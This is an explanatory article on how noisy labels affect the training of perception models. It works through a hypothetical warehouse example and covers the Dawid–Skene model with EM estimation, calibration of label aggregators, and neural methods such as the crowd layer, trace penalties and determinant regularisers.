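# Separating what labelers believe from what is true when training perception models

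## True states, beliefs and labels

A perception model is a program, usually a neural network, that takes in camera images, radar returns, medical scans or other sensor readings and reports what they contain, such as a pedestrian, a tumour or a crate left in an aisle. Developers mostly train these models on examples. Labelers, who may be people or other AI systems, attach a label to each of many thousands of readings, and a training procedure adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels. A label records what a labeler concluded, which may be wrong, although engineers often call labels "ground truth". Since 1979 statisticians have built models of labelers' errors to infer the right answer from many imperfect labels. It is harder than it looks to tell whether the answer they reach is the true state of the world or only a belief the labelers share.

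A labeler can be wrong about the true state, which is the fact a label should record whatever anyone believes. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) gives a medical example. A biopsy can usually settle whether a suspicious spot on a scan is cancer, but biopsies are expensive, invasive and potentially dangerous, so developers of diagnostic software often rely on radiologists' readings of the images instead. The true state is whether the patient has cancer, even if the radiologists disagree or, as occasionally happens, the biopsy is inconclusive.

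Questions of taste or offensiveness have no single true state for a model to get wrong. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) contrasts object recognition, where one can reasonably assume a single truth that all labelers approximate, with judgments such as whether a remark is offensive, where each labeler may hold a stable and defensible standard. If two labelers consistently apply different standards, neither has made a mistake, and a majority vote discards information about who takes offence at what.

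### From the true state to the label

The labeler's view is the information available at the time of labeling, which may be less than the sensors recorded. From this view, the labeler forms a belief about the true state and then enters a label, normally the one that matches the belief. Error can enter between the true state and the view, between the view and the belief, and between the belief and the label.

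Errors at the first step come from missing information. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) produced wrong labels by degrading only the images. They blurred images with known contents, added noise to them or lowered their contrast, then had a pool of trained classifiers label them. In one picture of a dog, lowering the contrast hides the fur and snout but leaves a silhouette, so "cat" becomes the plausible answer. In one version, they kept only images that every classifier had labeled correctly before the corruption, so any later disagreement had to come from the degraded picture. Because the classifiers were programs, the experiment shows how missing information can produce wrong labels, but not how often people make such errors.

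A view can also be poor because people have trouble reading the data, so a radar return can be on the screen and still add little to what a labeler can conclude. *RADIATE* (2020), which presents a driving dataset that pairs radar with cameras and laser scanners, explains that people find it hard to recognise objects in radar data. Its labelers therefore drew boxes around vehicles on the radar images only after checking the matching camera pictures.

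Errors at the second step happen when the view contains enough information but the labeler infers the wrong thing, and errors at the third when the labeler believes the right thing but enters the wrong one. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) includes examples of both among 18 recurring types of error, which it draws from interviews with 20 experts on automated driving. Labelers confuse cars, vans and trucks, and they trust the suggestions of automatic labeling tools too much. They get tired, and unstable software corrupts the coordinates of boxes they drew properly. Instructions can also fail, as when one expert recalled guidelines that never defined which pedestrians were "relevant", so that labelers lacked a definition rather than a fact. The list groups errors by their effect on the data rather than by the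 step that produced them, which is understandable because the label "truck" on a van doesn't show whether fog, a bad inference or a stray click put it there.

### A warehouse with forty hidden obstacles

In a hypothetical example, a warehouse camera captures 1,000 frames, and there is an obstacle on the floor in 200 of them. In 40 of those 200, the obstacle looks like empty floor to any person, as grey sheeting on grey concrete might. A second sensor detects it, and the perception model receives that sensor's readings, but the labelers either never see them or can't interpret them. Each labeler independently says "obstacle" 95% of the time when a frame looks as if it has one and 5% of the time when it doesn't.

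| Frames | True state | What a person sees | Chance that a labeler says "obstacle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | obstacle | obstacle | 95% |
| 40 | obstacle | empty floor | 5% |
| 800 | empty floor | empty floor | 5% |

A labeler who works through the whole set will mark 194 frames on average: 152 of the 160 frames with a visible obstacle and 42 of the 840 that look empty. That total is close to 200, but only 154 of the marked frames contain an obstacle.

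### What training on labels learns

Ordinary supervised training minimises a loss, a number that grows as the network's output departs from the label. Take one kind of input and suppose that labelers call it "obstacle" with probability *q*. If the network outputs probability *p*, its average cross-entropy loss (the usual choice for classification) is

L(*p*) = −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*).

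The slope of this curve is (*p* − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)), which is negative when *p* is below *q*, positive when it is above *q* and zero when *p* = *q*. The best possible output is therefore *q*, the probability of the label given the input, and the calculation does not involve the true state. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, state the same result for any number of classes: with unlimited data, training without correction arrives at the distribution of the noisy labels. With limited data, a large network can do even worse by memorising individual labels, including slips.

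How much does *q* depend on the truth? Write *η* for the probability, given everything the sensors recorded, that an obstacle is there, *m* for the chance that a labeler misses an obstacle at that input, and *f* for the chance of a false alarm there. Then

*q* = *η*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *η*)*f* = *f* + (1 − *m* − *f*)*η*.

If *m* and *f* add up to 1, the last term vanishes and the label carries no information about the true state. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) therefore assumes a sum below 1 at every input, because it would not be enough for labels to agree with the truth on average. This assumption fails for the hidden obstacles. A labeler who looks at that stretch of floor says "obstacle" 5% of the time whether or not anything lies on it, so *m* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.05. These sum to 1, and *η* drops out.

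Training on the warehouse labels thus pushes the network toward an output of 0.95 on 160 frames and 0.05 on the other 840. If outputs above one half count as detections, the network will detect 160 obstacles. It has the second sensor's readings and could in principle separate the 40 hidden obstacles from the 800 empty floors, but training on these labels discourages it from doing so. On a hidden obstacle, the average loss per label is about 2.85 for an output of 0.95 and 0.20 for an output of 0.05.

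Something similar happens with real driving data. *DinoRADE* (2026) describes a detector that combines radar with a camera, trained on 35,000 frames, in an estimated 4,900 of which weather fully blocks the camera. Among the detector's supposed false alarms, the developers found real vehicles that had no box in the labels, many of them parked or oncoming. Training and evaluation had both penalised the detector for these correct detections. The parallel is imperfect because nobody established why the boxes were missing. An automated pipeline had supplied some of the labels, and a vehicle left out by mistake would look the same in the labels as one the camera couldn't see.

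### Errors that average out and errors that do not

The JCGM, the international committee responsible for the vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that stays constant or varies predictably over repeated measurements. It defines random error as the part that varies unpredictably, which is generally assumed to average to zero. Predictability matters for a neural network because a sufficiently flexible one will learn any error that can be predicted from its input.

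Random labeling errors do little harm on visible obstacles in the warehouse, where they lower the output from 1 to 0.95 and leave the answer unchanged. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) reports that networks tolerated even noise skewed toward particular wrong labels, as long as the correct label remained the most likely by at least a small margin. Feng and colleagues call noise benign where it leaves the most likely class unchanged and malignant where it changes it. By that definition, the noise is benign on 960 warehouse frames and malignant on 40. However, their analysis assumes that a correct label is always more likely than any particular wrong one, so noise can be malignant only where the true class is itself uncertain. The hidden obstacles violate that assumption. The sensors leave no doubt about them, but they get the correct label only one time in twenty.

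Experiments on medical images support the contrast between random and consistent errors, with some complications. For *Label noise in segmentation networks*, Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021) trained networks to outline brain tumours, using outlines they had deliberately altered. Random warping, even when unrealistically strong, lowered the overlap between predicted and correct outlines by only 4 to 6%. Shifting every outline by the same 5 pixels lowered it by about 10%, and a 30-pixel shift roughly halved it for three of the four networks. The comparison slightly understates the harm from random error, because the researchers applied a new distortion each time an image came up in training, whereas a real dataset usually contains one fixed mistake per image. The harm from a consistent error is also not always proportional to its size. Cutting away the left half of every tumour outline lowered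 the overlap by only 5 to 8%, which surprised the researchers.

*Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 500 ultrasound images of the heart. Random errors again had little effect and systematic ones hurt more, but a standard network still performed reasonably well with systematic errors in up to half of the training images. This is probably because the errors were placed in a random subset of the images. Nothing in an image indicated whether its outline would be wrong, and up to the halfway mark correct outlines were at least as common as incorrect ones. Errors from hidden obstacles, by contrast, also follow a pattern in where they occur, and the second sensor's readings show exactly where that is.

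### Individual errors and shared blind spots

A labeler can make a systematic error that other labelers don't share. Chew and colleagues split a labeler's error into parts due to the item, the labeler and the moment. Someone who calls every van a truck errs systematically, but labelers without that habit will keep disagreeing. Statisticians can use those disagreements to estimate each labeler's confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each label for each right answer. Personal habits and momentary slips are both individual errors, meaning that, given the right answer, one labeler's mistake doesn't help predict whether another will make the same one.

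A shared blind spot is a kind of case that all or nearly all labelers get wrong in the same way. Labelers disagree on cases that are merely hard, which gives a warning anyone can act on, but they agree on a blind spot, so it looks like an easy case. Raykar and colleagues describe a small version in which one expert and several novices look at a scan, and the novices all make the same mistake and outvote the expert. In that example the expert at least dissents. In the warehouse no labeler knows better, and when one occasionally labels a hidden frame "obstacle", the label is correct only by accident.

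The theory of juries explains why adding labelers does not help when they all see the same misleading evidence. The classical jury theorem holds that if each juror is right more often than not, and jurors err independently given the truth, a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that jurors observe only the evidence presented in court, not guilt or innocence itself. Because they all see the same evidence, their votes are independent only given that evidence. Suppose the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. A larger jury is more certain to interpret the hair as a good reasoner would, but in this case a good reasoner would reach the wrong verdict. As the jury grows, its chance of a correct verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading.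 For warehouse frames with an obstacle, that limit is 160 out of 200, or 80%.

The ceiling is easy to overlook because the usual ways of measuring labelers' errors build it in. Chew and colleagues tried out their framework on 500 pairs of sentences, each labeled by four people, and counted any departure from the consensus label as an error. This is a common and practical choice when no answer key exists, but it means that when all four people made the same mistake on an item, their labels all counted as correct.

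Label models are statistical methods that treat the right answer as hidden and each label as a noisy report of it. They are much more refined than a majority vote because they weight labelers by reliability, estimate what each tends to confuse with what, and in recent versions learn all this together with the perception model. In the warehouse, they have to handle a 5% rate of slips and 40 obstacles that nobody saw. Can modelling the labelers' errors make the trained model report all 200 obstacles, rather than only the 160 that were seen?

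## The Dawid–Skene model: estimating error rates without an answer key

With an answer key, you can measure a labeler's errors by taking the frames that contain an obstacle and counting how many the labeler called empty. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate the same error rates without a key. Their problem came from medicine, where several doctors may take one patient's history and record different answers to the same question, and often nobody can look up which answer was right.

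Disagreements between labelers make it possible to estimate their error rates. If a doctor often disagrees with colleagues who agree with each other, that doctor is probably making mistakes, and their answers should count for less. This reasoning is circular, because judging the doctors requires the right answers, and finding those requires some idea of which doctors to trust. Dawid and Skene therefore start with a rough guess at the answers, use it to estimate each doctor's error rates, use those rates to improve the answers, and repeat.

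They demonstrated the method on a small dataset. Five anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. One of them rated every patient three times, several weeks apart, for a total of 315 ratings. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) refitted the model to these data in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* and mentioned that the anaesthetists worked from a standard form completed for each patient. All five therefore had the same information about each patient.

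### The model

The model is a recipe for generating labels. Suppose there are *K* possible labels. The recipe needs two sets of numbers:

- The class frequencies, where πₖ is the proportion of items that belong to latent class *k*.
- One confusion matrix per labeler, where θⱼ(*k*, *l*) is the probability that labeler *j* gives the label *l* to an item of latent class *k*. Each row of the matrix sums to 1.

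For each item, the recipe first draws a latent class according to the class frequencies. Each labeler then draws a label from the row of their own matrix that belongs to that class. The labelers draw separately, so the model treats every mistake as an individual error. This assumption, called conditional independence, allows the model to multiply the labelers' probabilities together. Since nobody observes the latent class, the model adds up the possibilities:

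P(labels on item *i*) = Σₖ πₖ Πⱼ θⱼ(*k*, *y*ᵢⱼ),

where *y*ᵢⱼ is the label that labeler *j* gave to item *i*. A labeler who skipped the item contributes no factor to the product, and the anaesthetist who rated everyone three times contributes three. Multiplying this expression over all items gives the likelihood, the probability of the whole dataset for a given choice of π and θ. Maximum likelihood estimation looks for the choice that makes the observed labels most probable.

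The model can have many parameters to estimate from a small dataset. With four categories and five anaesthetists, there are 3 free class frequencies and 12 free entries in each anaesthetist's matrix, which makes 63 numbers to estimate from 315 ratings. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey, *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, that the count grows with the number of labelers times the square of the number of categories.

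A full matrix can express differences that a single reliability score cannot. For example, a labeler might catch 99% of obstacles but also say "obstacle" on half of the empty frames. If 20% of frames contain obstacles, this labeler is right only about 60% of the time. But an "obstacle" label from them about doubles the odds that something is there, while an "empty" label divides those odds by 50. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, describe two extreme cases. A labeler who always gives the wrong one of two answers is as informative as a perfect one, provided the model has estimated the matrix correctly. A spammer whose labels do not depend on the item has a matrix with identical rows, so their labels cancel out when the model calculates the probability of each answer.

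Pullin and colleagues analyse a second dataset, in which five dentists judged from X-rays whether teeth had cavities. The fifth dentist resembles the nervous labeler, and was the only one to report a cavity in 789 of the teeth. The model, fitted only to the ratings, estimates that the other four dentists are highly accurate on healthy teeth and less accurate on decayed ones, while the fifth is much better at recognising decay than health.

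### Three labelers and eight patterns

Suppose now that the rates are known. Obstacles are in 20% of warehouse frames, and three labelers detect them with probabilities 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6. Their false-alarm rates are 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4. For this calculation, every obstacle is equally visible and the labelers err independently, so the 40 hidden obstacles are out of the picture. Bayes' rule turns the model into a probability for each frame:

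γᵢₖ = πₖ Πⱼ θⱼ(*k*, *y*ᵢⱼ) / Σₘ πₘ Πⱼ θⱼ(*m*, *y*ᵢⱼ).

The numerator is the share of the total probability that comes from class *k*, and the denominator is the sum of all the classes' shares. If the two weaker labelers call a frame "obstacle" and the best one calls it "empty", the share for an obstacle is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.0048, and the share for an empty floor is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.0608. The probability of an obstacle is then 0.0048 / 0.0656, or about 7%, although the majority voted for one. If only the best labeler says "obstacle", the shares are 0.0152 and 0.0192, and the probability is about 44%.

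| Best labeler | Middle labeler | Weakest labeler | Frames per 1,000 | Of these, with an obstacle | Probability of an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| obstacle | obstacle | obstacle | 94 | 91 | 97% |
| obstacle | obstacle | empty | 66 | 61 | 93% |
| obstacle | empty | obstacle | 36 | 23 | 64% |
| obstacle | empty | empty | 34 | 15 | 44% |
| empty | obstacle | obstacle | 66 | 5 | 7% |
| empty | obstacle | empty | 94 | 3 | 3% |
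| empty | empty | obstacle | 244 | 1 | 0.5% |
| empty | empty | empty | 366 | 1 | 0.2% |

One labeler can outvote two because a more reliable labeler's answer changes the odds of an obstacle by more. Each "obstacle" multiplies those odds by the labeler's detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 19 for the best labeler, 4 for the middle one and 1.5 for the weakest. Because these labelers are equally reliable on both kinds of frame, each "empty" divides the odds by the same amount. The two weaker labelers together can change the odds by a factor of only 6, compared with 19 for the best labeler. When only the best labeler says "obstacle", the three labels together raise the odds of an obstacle, but those odds start at one to four because most frames are empty, so "empty" remains slightly more likely.

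If the team accepts the more probable label for each frame, the model gets 46 frames in 1,000 wrong, while majority vote gets 102 wrong. Most of the difference comes from the 61 empty frames on which both weaker labelers raised a false alarm. Trusting only the best labeler would give 50 errors, so the model does only slightly better than that. It is still useful because, without an answer key, nobody knows at the start who the best labeler is.

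The model makes fewer errors overall than majority vote but misses more obstacles. It finds 175 of the 200, while majority vote finds 180 because it flags frames more readily, which also gives it 82 false alarms to the model's 21. A team that worries more about collisions than about needless stops could flag every frame the model rates above 40%, which would find 190 obstacles with 40 false alarms. Majority vote doesn't offer this choice, because a frame with a 93% chance of an obstacle and one with a 7% chance can both have two votes out of three.

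### Estimating everything at once

In practice the rates are unknown. The usual way to estimate them is expectation–maximisation (EM), an algorithm that alternates between estimating the hidden answers and re-estimating the rates.

1. Starting point: give every item a rough probability for each class, normally the share of labelers who voted for it. A frame with two votes out of three for "obstacle" starts at 67%.
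2. Maximisation step: re-estimate the rates as if these probabilities were real counts. The class frequency πₖ becomes the average of γᵢₖ over all items. The entry θⱼ(*k*, *l*) becomes the sum of γᵢₖ over the items that labeler *j* labeled *l*, divided by the sum of γᵢₖ over all the items that *j* labeled. A frame at 67% thus counts as two thirds of an obstacle and one third of an empty floor.
3. Expectation step: recompute every γᵢₖ from the new rates with Bayes' rule, as in the worked example.
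4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood hardly changes.

Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", and it is slow in the warehouse example. Suppose the labels on 1,000 frames occur exactly as often as the table predicts, and the procedure starts from the vote shares. After the first maximisation step, the estimated detection rates are 0.53 for the best labeler, 0.65 for the middle one and 0.74 for the weakest. The order is reversed because the weakest labeler says "obstacle" on 440 frames, against 230 for the best, and most of the vote share for "obstacle" falls on those 440 frames. Later rounds correct the order of the best and the weakest, but after seven more rounds the best labeler's estimated detection rate is still only 0.67, far short of 0.95.

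No round of EM can lower the likelihood, but the algorithm may stop at a local peak, where every small change makes the fit worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. It can also stall at a point that isn't a peak. If every item starts with equal probabilities for all classes, the maximisation step gives each labeler the same row for every class. The labels then no longer favour any class over another, and the expectation step returns the same equal probabilities. Zhao, Boyett and colleagues (2011), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of reviewers' acumen in central review setting*, identify this start as a saddle point from which the algorithm never moves. Practitioners therefore begin with vote shares, or run EM from several starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood.

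The likelihood can't determine which latent class is "obstacle" and which is "empty", though, because swapping the two names throughout and adjusting every matrix to match leaves it unchanged. Vote shares normally lead to the version in which most labelers are mostly right. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that with too many adversarial labelers the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies". Mathematicians have proved that, apart from this swap, the labels can determine the rates under suitable conditions, including conditional independence.

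### When there is too little data

EM can give a doubtful result when it has few examples of a category, as it did with the anaesthetists' ratings. Patient 36 received four ratings of 3 and three ratings of 4. According to Zhao and colleagues, the 1979 analysis nevertheless put this patient in category 4 with a probability of 100%. They found this hard to believe because the anaesthetists used category 4 least often and agreed unanimously on it for only one patient, which left little evidence of how any of them rated such patients.

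The false certainty comes from error rates estimated as exactly zero. If an anaesthetist never gave a rating of 1 to a patient whom the algorithm currently places in category 4, the most likely value for that entry of the matrix is zero. From then on, a single rating of 1 from that anaesthetist rules out category 4, however the other four rate the patient. Pullin and colleagues avoid this with a Bayesian version of the model. They give every row of every matrix a mild prior, worth roughly eight imaginary ratings of which 60% are correct, and average over all plausible rates instead of choosing the single best-fitting set.

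The refit by Pullin and colleagues puts only four patients in a different category than the 1979 analysis did, and all four are among the five whose categories are least certain in the refit. One of them, patient 36, moves to category 3. Zhao and colleagues, using a different modification, had moved the same four patients to the same categories and given patient 36 a 73% probability of being in category 3. They attributed the 1979 results to redundancy in the model and removed the class frequencies. Pullin and colleagues kept the class frequencies and got the same four changes, which suggests that the problem was drawing firm estimates from 45 patients rather than the model's structure.

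Large crowdsourcing projects have a similar problem, because each labeler sees only a fraction of the items. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019), a study of how to combine crowd labels, treats three or fewer labels per item as a difficult case. One remedy is to keep the estimated matrix of a labeler with few labels close to the group's average. Another is to simplify the matrices by treating all of a labeler's mistakes on a class as equally likely. This simplification can reduce accuracy. Even on the 45 patients, Pullin and colleagues found that the full matrices predicted held-out ratings somewhat better, presumably because anaesthetists who err are usually only one point off.

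### Hard items, outlines and programs

The basic model treats all items of a class as equally hard. *Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2009) drops that assumption in a model called GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties). Each labeler has an ability αⱼ, and each item has an easiness βᵢ, which is always positive. The probability that labeler *j* is right about item *i* is 1 / (1 + e^(−αⱼβᵢ)). A labeler with an ability of 1 is right 95% of the time when the easiness is 3 and 62% of the time when it is 0.5. A labeler with a negative ability tends to give the wrong answer. As an item gets harder, its easiness approaches zero and every labeler's chance of being right approaches one half. GLAD therefore predicts that labelers of positive ability will split over a hard image, and it cannot represent an image on which they reliably agree on the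 wrong answer.

Warfield, Zou and Wells adapted the approach to medical outlines in 2004. Their algorithm, STAPLE (simultaneous truth and performance level estimation), takes several outlines of the same tumour or organ and treats each point of the image as an item with two classes, inside and outside. EM estimates a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for each labeler, human or program, along with the probability that each point is inside. Neighbouring points usually belong to the same class, so the algorithm can also favour smooth shapes. A drawback is that the false-alarm rate depends on how much background the image includes. A labeler who wrongly marks 100 background points as tumour has a false-alarm rate of 10% if the background has 1,000 points and 0.1% if it has 100,000.

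Labelers can also be short programs. In data programming, which Ratner and colleagues introduced in 2016, engineers write rules such as "label the point 'obstacle' if the laser return is shorter than the distance to the floor". A rule may abstain when it does not apply. A statistical model called the label model estimates how often each rule is right from its agreements and disagreements with the others, then produces label probabilities for training the perception model. Conditional independence is especially doubtful here, since two rules that read the same faulty sensor will fail together. Engineers can declare the dependencies they know about.

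### How much better than a vote?

The benefit of Dawid–Skene depends on how much the labelers differ, because the model has little to reweight when they are equally good and have similar habits. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, compared three methods on simulated labelers who checked the categories of shop products. Weighting votes by a running reliability score barely improved on majority vote, while Dawid–Skene recovered the labels markedly better. The best classifier also performed better when trained on the Dawid–Skene labels. Since the labelers were simulated, the results show what the method can do under those conditions but not how real crowds behave.

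Passonneau and Carpenter tested the model on up to 25 labels per sentence from online workers, who chose which dictionary sense of a word each sentence used. For 42 of the 45 words, the model gave at least 80% of sentences a label with a probability above 99%, although trained students had agreed poorly on many of the same words. The crowd labels cost $0.33 per sentence, compared with $0.70 for the students' labels. There was no independent answer key, however, so the evidence that the labels are accurate comes partly from the model's own confidence.

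That confidence is often too high. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (October 2026), Singer, Arab and colleagues checked the probabilities from several methods against reference labels in 39 human-labeled datasets. If a method is calibrated, then, for example, 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% are correct. They grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The average gap was 13.6 percentage points for Dawid–Skene, 13.7 for GLAD and 12.0 for majority vote, whose probabilities were the vote shares.

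Majority vote is underconfident, while Dawid–Skene and GLAD are overconfident. Majority vote is underconfident because a vote share is not a probability of being right. Under the jury theorem's assumptions, if each labeler in a large crowd is right 60% of the time, the vote share settles near 60% even though the majority is almost always correct. On the six datasets with at least 1,000 items and an average of ten or more labels per item, the gap for Dawid–Skene fell to 5.4 points, while majority vote stayed at 12.3. Having many items or many labels per item, but not both, made little difference.

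Singer and colleagues also prove that Bayes' rule gives perfectly calibrated probabilities when the model and its rates are correct, so overconfidence must come from wrong rates or wrong assumptions. Small samples produce wrong rates, as they did for patient 36. Dependence between labelers could also cause overconfidence. Suppose the middle labeler in the warehouse copied the best one. An "obstacle" label from the best labeler alone justifies a probability of 83%, but a model that counted the copy as a second, equally good opinion would give 99%.

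One comparison in the study hints at such an effect. Labelers judged whether the first sentence implied the second in 800 pairs. With human labelers, the gap was 6.8 points for Dawid–Skene and 16.9 for majority vote. With eleven language models, it was 8.9 for Dawid–Skene and 1.5 for majority vote. Language models that share mistakes would produce this pattern, because agreement among them would be weaker evidence than agreement among independent labelers. The study did not test that explanation, and its theory assumes conditional independence.

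Temperature scaling, a standard fix, raises all the probabilities to a common power and rescales them to sum to 1. It cut the average gap for Dawid–Skene on the human datasets from 13.6 points to 5.9. Learning the right power requires items with known answers, which the 1979 method was designed to do without.

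## Neural networks that learn each labeler's errors

The Dawid–Skene model uses only the labels, so it ignores useful information in the images. Two frames that look alike probably have the same contents, so a label on one is some evidence about the other. Since 2010, researchers have developed methods that train the perception model and estimate the labelers' error rates at the same time. In their survey, Ibrahim and colleagues contrast these end-to-end methods with the two-stage approach of merging the labels first and then training on the result. The two-stage approach is easier to compute, but end-to-end methods often perform better, possibly because they use the images and the labels jointly.

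### One classifier and one matrix per labeler

The end-to-end design has two parts. A classifier takes an input *x* and outputs *f*(*x*), a list of class probabilities. Each labeler *j* has a confusion matrix θⱼ, which converts those probabilities into a prediction of that labeler's answer:

P(labeler *j* gives label *l* to *x*) = Σₖ *f*ₖ(*x*) θⱼ(*k*, *l*).

The loss is the cross-entropy between this prediction and the label that *j* gave, summed over all labels from all labelers. Gradient descent can train the classifier and the matrices together. At deployment, the developers discard the matrices and keep *f*(*x*), which they treat as the probability of each true state.

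In the warehouse, labelers mark "obstacle" on 95% of the frames with a visible obstacle and on 5% of the frames that look empty. If the classifier gives a frame an obstacle probability of *u*, the predicted chance of an "obstacle" label is 0.95*u* + 0.05(1 − *u*), or 0.05 + 0.9*u*. For a visible obstacle, this chance should equal 0.95, so the loss is smallest at *u* = 1. Ordinary training would have settled at *u* = 0.95, because without the matrix to account for the labelers' errors, the classifier has to reproduce them.

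Sharing one classifier also links labelers who never label the same frame. Suppose one person labels frames "obstacle" that closely resemble frames another person labels empty. A classifier tends to give similar outputs for similar frames, so the two people's matrices must account for the difference. This is why some of these methods work even with a single label per image.

### From EM to the crowd layer

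Raykar and colleagues built an early version around logistic regression, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. They kept Dawid and Skene's EM algorithm, but started each item from the classifier's output for it instead of using the same class frequencies for every item. The maximisation step still re-estimates the labelers' rates, and it also retrains the classifier using the current probabilities as targets.

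The classifier's output thus counts as evidence alongside the votes. When only the best of the three warehouse labelers said "obstacle", the labels and the 20% base rate gave a 44% probability of an obstacle. If the classifier rates that frame at 50%, the same labels give 76%, and if it rates the frame at 5%, they give 14%.

The main test with real labelers used breast MRI scans of 75 lesions. Four radiologists had rated the lesions, and biopsies had determined which were malignant. The test measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen malignant lesion above a randomly chosen benign one. A classifier trained on majority votes scored 0.828, the joint method 0.879, and a classifier trained on the biopsy results 0.909. In a larger test with simulated radiologists, joint estimation scored 0.905, compared with 0.884 for estimating the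 labels first and then training on them.

EM is hard to use with deep networks because retraining the network fully at every maximisation step takes too long, and updating the labelers' rates after every small batch of images leaves too little evidence for each update. *Deep Learning from Crowds* (Rodrigues and Pereira, 2018) avoids EM by making the matrices part of the network. Its "crowd layer" follows the classifier's output and holds one matrix of weights per labeler, which gradient descent trains like any other weights. Each matrix starts as the identity, so training begins from the assumption that every labeler is right.

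They tested the crowd layer on LabelMe, a collection of photographs of eight kinds of scene, such as streets, forests and coasts. Online workers gave 1,000 photographs an average of 2.5 labels each, and 69% of the labels were correct. A network trained on majority votes classified 76.7% of 1,688 other photographs correctly. Merging the labels with Dawid–Skene before training raised this to 80.8%, EM with a deep network to 82.7%, and the crowd layer to 83.2%. The difference between the last two is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the crowd layer's advantage over EM is mostly that it is simpler and faster. Training on the correct labels gave 90.0%, so modelling the workers' errors closed about half of the gap between majority voting and correct labels.

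### Keeping the noise out of the classifier

The loss depends only on the product of the classifier's output and the matrix, and many pairs have the same product. In the warehouse, one solution has the right matrix and a classifier that outputs 1 and 0. Another has an identity matrix, which treats the labelers as perfect, and a classifier that outputs 0.95 and 0.05. Both predict the labels equally well, as do all the solutions between them, but in the second the classifier's output includes the labelers' errors. Rodrigues and Pereira noticed a related problem when they gave the crowd layer more parameters than one matrix per labeler, and warned that the classifier's output could then stop being a meaningful shared estimate of the truth.

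*Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) adds a penalty to the loss, equal to a small constant times the trace of each labeler's matrix. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, which are the chances of a correct label for each class. The penalty pushes training towards the least accurate labelers who could have produced the observed labels. The identity matrix has a trace of 2 and the correct warehouse matrix has a trace of 1.9, so the penalty is smaller for the correct one.

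The need to fit the labels keeps the penalty from making the labelers look even worse. If the diagonal entries were 0.9, the trace would fall to 1.8, but the predicted chance of an "obstacle" label could never exceed 90%, whatever the classifier output. Labelers give that label on 95% of the frames with visible obstacles, so the model would fit the labels less well. The penalty has to be weak enough for the fit to take priority, and Tanno and colleagues found that the estimated matrices become too diffuse when the penalty is too strong.

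The general argument is short. Write *p*ᵢⱼ for the share of class-*i* images that the classifier puts in class *j*, and θ̂ for an estimated matrix that, combined with this classifier, reproduces a labeler's true error rates θ. Then

θ(*i*, *i*) = Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ θ̂(*j*, *i*) ≤ θ̂(*i*, *i*).

The sum is an average of the estimated chances of label *i* across classes, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, which by assumption is the chance for class *i* itself. Every diagonal entry of the estimate is therefore at least as large as the corresponding true entry, and all of them match only if the classifier makes no mistakes. With several labelers, the assumption needs to hold only for their average matrix, so for each label, labelers must on average be more likely to use it on its own class than on any other.

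With many classes, labelers can meet this condition while being wrong most of the time. Tanno and colleagues simulated five labelers of handwritten digits, each of whom always mistook a given digit for the same wrong one when they erred. The condition held when the labelers were right 30% of the time but failed at 25%, where the accuracy of every method tested dropped steeply.

An experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, simulated four very different labelers who averaged 45% accuracy. One consistently gave the classes the wrong names. When all four labeled every image, a network trained on majority votes reached 52.3% accuracy and the full method reached 81.2%. Without the penalty the method still reached 80.3%, so most of the gain came from giving each labeler a matrix, though the penalty roughly halved the error in the estimated matrices. With one label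 per image, the full method reached 77.7%, compared with 36.0% for a network that treated the labels as correct.

*Deep Learning from Crowdsourced Labels* (Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu, 2023) uses geometry to address the same ambiguity. If a classifier keeps the labelers' noise, its outputs stop short of 0 and 1, so they lie closer together. The paper's regulariser rewards outputs that are further apart. It measures their spread with a determinant, which gives the area or volume that a set of vectors spans. For one frame with a visible obstacle and one empty frame, the noisy outputs (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95) span an area of 0.9, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) span an area of 1. When there are many labelers and few images, the paper recommends a variant that works on the labelers' matrices.

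In one of their tests, the labelers were five poorly trained classifiers, each of which labeled about a tenth of 10,000 handwritten digits. A network trained on majority votes was right 83.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the crowd layer, 64.5% for the trace penalty, and 87.2% for the spread-out classifier. With labels this sparse, about four in five of the labeled images have just one label, so majority voting mostly means accepting the only label. It was still far more accurate than the crowd layer and the trace penalty, which model the labelers' errors without a constraint suited to the data.

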